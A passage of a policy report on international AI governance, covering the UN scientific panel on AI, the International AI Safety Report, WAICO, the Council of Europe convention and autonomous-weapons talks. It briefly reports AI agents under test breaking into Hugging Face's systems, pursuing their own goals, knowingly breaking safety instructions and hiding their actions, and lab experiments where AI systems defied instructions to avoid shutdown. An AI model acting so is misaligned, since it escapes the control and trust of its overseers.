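Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said at its July launch that AI was outpacing "governments' ability to adapt," according to The Express Tribune. That doesn't mean every rule must change as fast as AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare what AI systems can do with the capacity of people and institutions to control them. They point out that control may still be adequate when this gap grows, if the safeguards had a margin to spare, and may already be inadequate when the gap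 stays the same. So it is better to ask whether each rule would still work on next year's systems.

Thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model have become outdated quickly. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Very few models had passed that mark when negotiators settled on it in late 2023, but the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025, so the threshold can cover models that are no longer at the frontier. It also misses some improvements in frontier models, because Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from refining a model after its main training and from letting it compute for longer before it answers. The Act's drafters expected some of this and let the European Commission change the number without a new law.

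A rule that names a particular test has the same weakness. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8 percent to 45 percent in 16 months. Regulators would soon have learned very little from a pass mark that seemed demanding at the start.

Rules about outcomes, such as the general ban on chemical weapons or WHO's four questions about an outbreak, last much longer. Similarly, a rule that a company must report any serious incident, or pay for the damage its system causes, doesn't depend on how the system works or how capable it is.

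These rules also have limits. Liability applies only after the harm, so it does little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for. It is also hard to hold someone responsible when anyone can download a model and alter it. Reporting works only if someone notices the incident, as the late discovery of Ebola in Ituri showed. Long-lived rules still need people with current knowledge to apply them.

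### Does AI spread slowly enough to give governments time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments have more time than one would expect from the capability figures. New methods have to become useful products, then people have to adopt them, and then organizations have to reorganize their work around them. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first, because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period.

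The 2026 evidence on adoption counts partly against them. The February report by Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. By July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the number of people using conversational AI at more than a billion. The internet took about 15 years after the World Wide Web appeared to reach a billion users.

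But people can use a chatbot, for a recipe say, without reorganizing anything. The panel treats access, adoption and diffusion as separate stages and says that access alone does not create economic value. The Danish job figures fit the slow view, as do adoption rates, which probably remain below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told reporters that the models' failures on METR's open-ended tasks were no surprise. Even at OpenAI, where staff have strong reasons to use AI well, agents working alone failed at most of the tasks lasting two to four hours.

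The slow-diffusion argument is strongest for effects that depend on millions of people changing how they work. The World Bank's lending and the IMF's advice on jobs mostly concern effects of this kind, so these bodies may well have years to adjust. The argument is much weaker where a few people can do the damage. A criminal group can use a new model for cyberattacks soon after its release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. AI research is another exception, because the people who build the systems are also their earliest and heaviest users. For these dangers, international bodies would have to keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities, not just its adoption.

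### What needs updating in weeks, in a year and in a decade

An international body has to keep its information current to within weeks on what the newest models can do, warnings of serious incidents, and the tests that evaluators use. This pace is demanding but possible, since METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon and leading models can appear less than three months apart. Member states don't need to vote on any of this, just as they didn't vote on WHO's quick declaration of the 2026 Ebola emergency.

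Technical rules, including computing thresholds, lists of dangerous capabilities, required safety tests and practical guidance, need review about once a year. In a year the horizon grows 3 to 8 times, which is enough to make a number or a test obsolete but probably not to overturn the reasons for having one. Members of the ozone treaty worked at a similar pace, with adjustments becoming binding within 8 to 10 months. Analysis of AI's effects on jobs and growth can also be updated yearly, because new statistics arrive about that often. The assumptions behind the analysis need checking just as often, as the IMF's estimate of exposed jobs shows.

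A body's purposes, voting rules, membership and members' basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents and preventing certain outcomes, can stay the same for a decade or so. They have to last, since ratifying changes to them can take that long. If drafters put a computing threshold or a named test in this part of a treaty, it would be out of date within a year, and changing it may take nine years.

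## Can an international scientific panel keep governments' knowledge of AI current?

The capabilities of the newest AI systems change within weeks, and governments have set up one international body to keep them informed. An advisory group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed a permanent scientific panel. World leaders accepted the idea in September 2024 as part of a broader agreement, the Global Digital Compact. Diplomats then spent eleven months on the details, and on August 26, 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote.

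The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and don't represent their governments or employers. They publish one report a year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and can add short briefs on subjects they choose. They review existing research and do none of their own. The General Assembly excluded military uses and asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive," so members describe the evidence but don't recommend what to do about it.

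More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres proposed 40 of them after three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on March 3, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

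The panel worked quickly. It held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and released a preliminary report on July 1. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch that the panel had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures running through May. Its first thematic brief followed on September 21, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

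*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, describes two lessons from the incident. The obvious one was about neglected cybersecurity basics, and the graver one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Researchers had long warned that a loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory." The panel's members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could control more capable agents.

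The panel's July report cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Within weeks, the members had a case from outside the laboratory. Their next annual report is due in May 2027, so without the brief, governments would have waited ten months for the panel's view of this important new evidence.

After leaders agreed to create the panel, governments took 17 months to set it up, and its members then wrote their first report in four. A smaller group of governments had already shown that setup could go faster. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, they asked for what became the *International AI Safety Report*, and an interim version came out six months later.

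### What the quick reports give up

The panel most closely resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years and an IPBES assessment about three, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). In both bodies, scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, while governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers.

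An AI assessment on the climate panel's seven-year schedule would be obsolete by the time it was published, because the length of task that AI systems can complete would have grown more than a thousandfold, even at the slower recent rate. A yearly report would also let members correct a mistake within a year instead of leaving it in place for seven.

But long cycles allow for work that a six-week draft can't include, such as outside review. The AI panel's members wrote the July report largely among themselves and described it as a foundation for consulting other experts later. Oweke noted that the briefs get even less scrutiny, and the panel released the first one as an "advance unedited version." The panel's forty members do review the text in a sense, since they come from different fields and argue over it. Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation,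 so the report was the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling." This process should catch exaggeration, but it is less likely to catch an error that most members share. The risk is especially high for a brief on a recent incident, because few people have seen the evidence and governments are likely to read the brief while they are deciding what to do.

The other loss is government consent, since no government has approved anything in the AI panel's reports. Delegates go through the climate panel's summary line by line, which is slow and often bitter, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later.

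The *International AI Safety Report* is a compromise between the two. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead it, and published the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organizations. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers kept full control of the text, so governments could comment but not veto. A year was still too long to wait for news, so the team published two short updates between the reports, in October and November 2025.

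| Publication | Time to produce | Review before publication | Do governments approve it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPCC assessment | 6 to 7 years | Outside experts and governments | Yes, the summary |
| IPBES assessment | About 3 years | Outside experts and governments | Yes, the summary |
| *International AI Safety Report* | About a year | Outside experts, government nominees, companies, civil society | No |
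| UN AI panel's first report | 4 months from first meeting | Mainly the panel's own members | No |
| UN AI panel's first brief | 2 months from the incident | Mainly the panel's own members, released before editing | No |

Bengio and his team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The two groups still overlap. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, two senior advisers to his 2026 report sit on it, and its members cite his report several times. When the two groups agree, as they do on how quickly AI is improving and how hard it is to test, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

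### Independence from governments and companies

Governments disagreed about how much say they should have over the panel. Oweke reported that developing countries wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide its administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) offers a middle course, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) sets out the mechanism. An advisory council could change the wording of a report, and would approve the final version by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds. This would have stopped any single state from blocking a report and encouraged governments to support the result, though a large enough group of them could still have weakened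 a finding they disliked.

The rich countries largely got their way, and the dispute moved to whether the panel is as independent as its name implies. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden raised the question a week after the July report. They wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings or whether members set their own agenda. Dignum was not hostile to the idea of a panel, having served on the advisory group that proposed it.

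The UN has a fairly good answer to the first point. Its officials say that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings, and the members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The members also chose the subject of their first brief, which was not among the topics they had listed in July. Governments still have some indirect influence, because they appoint the members and can decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel. Members who want it to continue therefore have some reason not to offend too many governments.

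Nearly all governments wanted protection from the technology companies. Oweke pointed out that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. In February 2025 the CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, had asked the UN to include experts who could speak for "pro-innovation approaches" to governing AI. The case for including company researchers is that companies have much of the relevant expertise, and four people can't outvote thirty-six. But the four might still soften the panel's text, because members negotiate it until nearly everyone accepts it.

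Members have to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests to the UN. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel's report doesn't make these disclosures public. They compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews them confidentially. The panel also named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) without giving amounts or conditions, they noted. They stressed that none of this showed that anyone had captured the panel. That seems right, but publishing the declarations would cost very little, so it is hard to see a good reason for leaving them out.

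The support staff may also influence the panel. According to Oweke, member states did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete with one another for AI work and money. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from several other agencies. As a safeguard, staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance.

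### Unwritten rules and a disputed definition

Oweke worried mainly about procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, an assembly of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and decision-making. Governments couldn't agree on such rules for the AI panel, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel's members to write their own. By contrast, a European Commission regulation (2025) requires the European Union's separate panel of AI experts, which helps enforce the AI Act, to adopt rules of procedure and review them at least every two years.

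One benefit of the missing rules is that no government can use them to delay a report. But when the members published in July, they did not explain how they choose topics, weigh evidence or settle disagreements. They said only that the text represented "a broad consensus" and that nobody had to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues thought this smoothed over real disagreement, although the General Assembly had asked for an independent scientific assessment and the panel says documenting disagreements is part of its job. They wanted the panel to present competing views and state its confidence in each finding. This is their strongest criticism, because a minister who reads that safeguards are inadequate can't tell whether 39 members were sure of it or 25 thought it likely.

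Some of their other criticisms are less convincing. They argued that the report gave most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some prominent members. However, only one of its seven subject chapters is mainly about security, and others cover child safety, languages, human rights and jobs. They also said that the members warned against relying on companies' tests of their own systems but relied on such evidence themselves, for example on how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing. That figure comes from METR, a nonprofit, not a developer, although METR can measure only the models that companies let it use.

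The panel's definition of AI then drew criticism. The panel described AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act," mentioning neither objectives nor designers. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compared this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to operate with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored the idea of design. Salvaggio argued that the panel's wording makes AI look like something nobody built, and that other institutions will copy it into policies that overlook the companies responsible.

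Elsewhere, the members wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, which Salvaggio acknowledged, and that private firms make many of the decisions about training, safeguards and release. The September brief also gives a reason to be careful with the older wording. If training can give an agent goals that nobody chose, a definition that covers only systems with "human-defined objectives" could leave out the most worrying ones. Still, the definition could have mentioned that people build and train these systems without becoming less accurate. No legal duties in the General Assembly's resolution depend on the definition, so the harm is small unless legislators borrow the text.

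### Where the knowledge is

These disputes concern how members use the evidence they get. A harder problem is that they don't get most of the relevant evidence. Companies have the strongest models, including some unreleased ones, along with usage records and internal test results. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledged in July that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. The panel also wrote that researchers can't check some methods for detecting dishonest behavior unless a company gives them access to a model's internal workings.

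Companies opened up somewhat to outside evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

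This is much better than reading a company's own summary. However, outside evaluators need the companies' permission, and redaction can remove what matters most, as it did with much of the evidence in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. The organizations in these announcements are all private. None of the agreements gives a UN body the same access, and the General Assembly gave its panel no right to demand access.

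Some governments have built their own expertise. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after giving a predecessor task force £100 million, and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test leading companies' models, sometimes before release. The United States has a similar center in its Commerce Department. In November 2024, the institutes and equivalent offices of nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. Members have since tested models together, partly to find out whether different teams get the same results. China was not among the founding members.

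The institutes' work is more current than a panel's review of published studies can be. But the institutes rely largely on companies' cooperation, and a government may keep its institute's findings secret, especially those about cyberattacks or weapons. The UN panel's members called the network and similar forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc." The British institute provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, so what people learn from testing models can reach those who write for governments fairly directly. The UN panel has no institute supporting it in this way.

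The differences in money are just as large. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and otherwise asked for donations. It made no provision for paying the members, who have other jobs. The panel's July report lists 21 support staff, nine of them rapporteurs from other parts of the UN. Under the European Commission's rules for its own panel, experts should receive adequate pay for work its AI Office requests. An unpaid professor with a full-time job can help review the literature for six weeks, but would be much less likely to spend months examining a company's unreleased model.

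The UN panel's members work from existing research, so the panel will usually report findings after others have. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, and the panel's brief followed in September. The brief put the incident in the context of other research and reached every government at once, which METR could not easily have done. It is less likely that the panel could have discovered such an incident itself. The panel can only pass on warnings that a company or an evaluator has made public, although its *FAQ* calls it an "early-warning system."

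This matters less for countries that have no evaluators. In July the panel cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. For officials there, a free yearly summary from scientists of 37 countries may well be the best information they have. When a reporter asked why the IMF and the World Bank seemed less worried about AI, Bengio replied that studies of its economic effects take one or two years, during which AI keeps improving, and that these institutions' usual caution might not suit such a fast-moving subject.

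### Do the leading governments accept the findings?

The panel could change what governments do in the way Ernst Haas described only if its members produced consensual knowledge and a dominant coalition accepted it.

The UN panel's members have produced the first half of this on a few subjects. They agree that AI is improving quickly, that a handful of firms control it, and that nobody can yet guarantee control of highly autonomous systems. Ressa said that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place." Most of these findings are descriptions, though, and governments would also need to know causes. In July the members said they couldn't draw confident conclusions about whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect employment, how much it helps people make biological weapons, or whether existing rules on AI work.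 The September brief, the panel's least reviewed publication, comes closest to what Haas had in mind because it explains how a loss of control could happen and what would prevent it.

A dominant coalition on frontier AI is mostly missing. It would have to include the United States and China, whose institutions produced 59 and 35 of the 107 notable models that the panel counted in 2025. About three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters is in the United States. The American government let the resolution creating the panel pass in 2025, but when the General Assembly considered the panel's appointments in February 2026, an American representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. This objection seems exaggerated, since the panel has no authority over AI and can't even make recommendations.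 The Philippine newspaper Inquirer also reported American concern about a "nontransparent" selection. China is among the 32 governments and organizations that nominated advisers for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, but the United States is not.

China has been friendlier to the panel. Two Chinese nationals sit on it, as do two Americans, and the state news agency Xinhua quoted both co-chairs at length in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is evidence that China tolerates the panel, but neither China nor the United States is known to have changed a policy because of its findings.

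At the launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP said the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change while governments did too little, and asked whether a panel that can't make recommendations would do any better. Bengio answered that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence, and mentioned the political fights over the IPCC's summaries. Governments are supposed to discuss policy separately, at the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ressa said the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribed nothing.

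Keeping the AI panel's experts separate from the diplomats probably does protect the science. But the ozone treaty's experts were also separate, and their advice led to action because the treaty's members had to review their limits regularly and could tighten them quickly. The AI panel's reports go to a meeting that makes no binding decisions. American officials may reach the same conclusions as the panel through their own institute's tests or an incident they can't ignore. It would then be hard to tell how much the panel contributed, though its reports could still give other governments a common starting point for talks with the United States.

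## Have governments given any international body power over advanced AI?

No international body can order a company or a government to change how it builds or releases frontier AI. The UN's scientific panel can describe the evidence about AI but can't tell anyone what to do. Since 2019 governments have adopted principles, held summits, opened a treaty for signature and founded an organization, usually without merging or closing existing bodies or agreements. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning several overlapping bodies and agreements on one subject, with none in charge of the others.

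The steps differ in how much authority governments handed over. A new mandate lets a body do something that no body was authorized to do before. An added task extends an existing body's work to AI under powers it already has. A meeting places no new limits on governments.

| Step | Work began | Result | Who joined | What it can compel | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD principles | 2018 | Adopted May 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | 42 countries at first | Nothing | Added task |
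| UNESCO recommendation | November 2019 | Adopted November 2021 | All 193 members | Nothing | Added task |
| Council of Europe convention | 2022 | Open for signature since September 2024, not in force | 20 countries and the EU; only the EU has ratified | Duties for governments that ratify, without penalties | New mandate |
| AI summits | 2023 | Four, from November 2023 to February 2026 | 28 countries and the EU signed at the first | Nothing | Meetings |
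| UN Global Dialogue | September 2024 | First session July 2026 | 163 countries | Nothing | Meeting |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | Signed July 2026, not in force | 38 countries by November 2026 | Annual dues | New mandate |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Decision to draft rules, November 2026 | Members of a UN weapons convention | Nothing yet | Meetings, then an added task |
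| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | By July 2026 | Announced September 2026 | Two countries | Nothing | Meetings |

By early November 2026, neither of the two new mandates had taken effect.

### Principles, then a treaty

The members of the OECD and six other countries adopted the first set of principles in May 2019. They agreed, among other things, that AI systems should be transparent and secure and that someone should be accountable for them. They updated the definition of AI in 2023, and in 2024 they added to the principles that people should be able to override or shut down a system that behaves harmfully. The principles are an OECD recommendation, so they have no legal force.

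UNESCO's members followed in November 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI, also non-binding. All 193 members approved it, but the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. Both organizations already issued recommendations on many subjects, so neither needed a new mandate to issue one on AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, went further. Its convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature on September 5, 2024, is the first legally binding treaty on AI. Governments that ratify it must address the risks from AI used by both public authorities and private companies, but they can choose how to do so for companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists some of their choices. Norway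 will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures." The EU will rely on its existing AI Act, so its ratification probably adds little to what companies there already have to do.

The convention's members will meet to review one another's reports, but they have no inspectors or court. The convention does not cover national defense, and governments may exempt work that protects national security. Those exemptions matter for frontier AI because governments are particularly interested in its military and cyber uses.

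According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the organization. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatures but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed but not ratified. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and nothing in the current administration's policy suggests it will ratify.

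### Summits and a dialogue

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. France replaced "safety" with "action" in the title of the third, held in Paris in February 2025, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) reported that many attendees saw the Paris summit as a trade show. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026 and emphasized AI's benefits and how to share them among countries.

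The summits did not require governments to do anything, but they prompted governments to open national AI safety institutes and to commission the *International AI Safety Report*. The institutes and the report lasted because particular governments paid for them and employed people to do the work, whereas declarations depend on the next host's interest.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, has a similar problem. In 2023 it started the Hiroshima AI Process, in which companies voluntarily report how they manage risks. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leaders' texts from their summit in Évian, France, that June did not mention it. At Évian the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of leading AI companies.

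These forums left out most of the world. Chesterman cited a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives. Governments created the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance partly to correct this. They set it up together with the scientific panel and held its first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The session drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026).

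According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the Dialogue's purpose is to exchange good practices, share national experience and build common approaches. ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, is one of four UN offices that share the Dialogue's secretariat. The session's main product was a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Such a summary does not bind any government, and the chairs can write one without settling disagreements.

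One such disagreement appeared in the preparations for Geneva, when the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, data and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. A government can care about risk and still put capacity-building first, because it can't do much about safety without engineers who understand AI. Still, the ranking suggests that most governments want an international body to give them access to AI more than they want it to restrain the companies that build it.

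Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) examined a proposal from the session for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives. It concluded that this could not impose binding constraints on the United States or China but could help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica suggested agreeing by 2027 on a minimum set of common practices, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports in a compatible format. Incident reports would probably be the most useful of these for frontier AI, because few governments can discover incidents themselves.

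The Dialogue may not last long enough to do this. More than 500 of the submissions asked for it to continue, but the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### The American position

The United States took part in Geneva at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Washington argued at the Dialogue that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap, open models as a public good. American officials had already objected to UN authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts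 by international bodies to take centralized control of AI. An American representative raised a similar objection to the scientific panel in February 2026.

American officials accept some government power over AI. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The US government can therefore stop the release of a frontier model within days, which no international body can do.

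Chesterman thinks this kind of power is less secure than it looks, because private companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. The wording of the 2024 Global Digital Compact reflects this. Governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. American export controls on advanced chips show that a state can still cut off something the companies need, but only the few states that have the chips, data centers and developers can do this.

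The United States does work with other governments on AI, mainly on supply. Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and AI. Its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including Germany and the EU, after a June 2026 meeting in Washington. That July, Tanner and colleagues organized a discussion among officials and experts, and reported that several participants questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

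### A new organization in a year

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, is the only new organization among these steps. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it on July 26, 2025, at a yearly AI conference in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, with the UN Secretary-General present.

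Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the treaty article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI and is meant to spread access to the technology and address its risks collectively. Its functions include matching members that need AI with members that supply it, building members' capacity, encouraging open-source development, and aligning members' strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a company, delay a model or penalize a member.

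Magliveras thought WAICO might still produce legally binding principles without a further treaty, but that seems unlikely in the near term. Members decide in a Council, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting, and two-thirds of all members make a quorum. If 37 countries were members, 25 would make a quorum and as few as 17 could then carry a decision. Governments have usually accepted being outvoted only on narrow technical matters, such as the limits in the ozone treaty, and "governance rules" for AI are much broader.

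The treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras worried about what would happen if few others followed. With only three members, two make a quorum, and if one of those two abstained, the other could decide alone. This is an extreme case, but early members could shape the rules of procedure and the first program before most signatories have a vote.

Funding could also give some members more influence than others. Members pay annual dues based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided the gifts don't distort WAICO's purposes. If most of the money came from China and Chinese companies, WAICO would have the problem that Haas described in bodies that depend on voluntary gifts.

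Eight more countries soon signed. SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, lists all 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Iran, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. The 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese estimate that SESEC quotes. No EU member signed, nor did the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. India stayed out although it belongs to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that some analysts see as WAICO's origin. Georgia is the only country to have signed both the WAICO treaty and the Council of Europe's convention.

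*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper from June, predicted this pattern before the signing. It expected members to be mostly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, with no political conditions for joining and little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group now run through the OECD. All three predictions held up well, with Brazil, Senegal and Serbia among the few countries in both groups. They weren't very risky, since China had spent almost a year presenting WAICO as a body for developing countries.

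WAICO formed quickly mainly because it required little of its members. China wrote the plan and provided the headquarters, so nobody had to reconcile rival drafts. The plan's main ideas had been public since China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Membership is open to every state, and a member can leave with a year's notice. WAICO also offers governments help with building their own capacity, which they said they wanted most in the UN's consultation. Countries that disliked the plan stayed away, so China didn't need their agreement.

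That also limits what WAICO could do about frontier AI. American companies build many of the strongest models, and their government hasn't joined. Some participants in the July discussion saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They spoke anonymously at an event hosted by Western researchers, but WAICO's functions so far support that view. Its capacity-building may prove useful, and SESEC asked whether members that receive it will also adopt Chinese-led standards.

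In November 2026, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve the WAICO treaty. Two more ratifications would bring it into force, which could easily happen in 2027. But WAICO will not change what any government or company does until it has staff, money and a program.

### Thirteen years to start drafting

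Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, moved far more slowly. In 2013 a UN human rights investigator called for a moratorium on these weapons. The next year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, took up the subject. A group of government experts has met annually since 2017. According to Chesterman, the talks got stuck largely on definitions, especially of "lethal autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control."

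On November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts have two years to write a text and that nobody has decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. If the experts finish on time, governments will have spent 15 years getting to a draft. National rules can change much faster. In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

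The talks on autonomous weapons differ from WAICO mostly in who has to agree and what they give up. A useful rule would restrict the armed forces of the countries best able to build these weapons, and because the convention's members customarily decide by consensus, any of those countries can hold it up. Chesterman observed that governments tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as they became more able to deploy such weapons. Governments also judged actual use inconsistently. Many quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathized with its defense against Russia.

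Some of the delay had better reasons, since rules that defined autonomous weapons in 2014 would probably have described them badly. A vague definition could have banned existing air defenses or missed cheap drones. But the experts could have drafted a general rule that a person must remain responsible for each attack, much as the general ban on chemical weapons covers poisons invented later.

### Does major change require a crisis?

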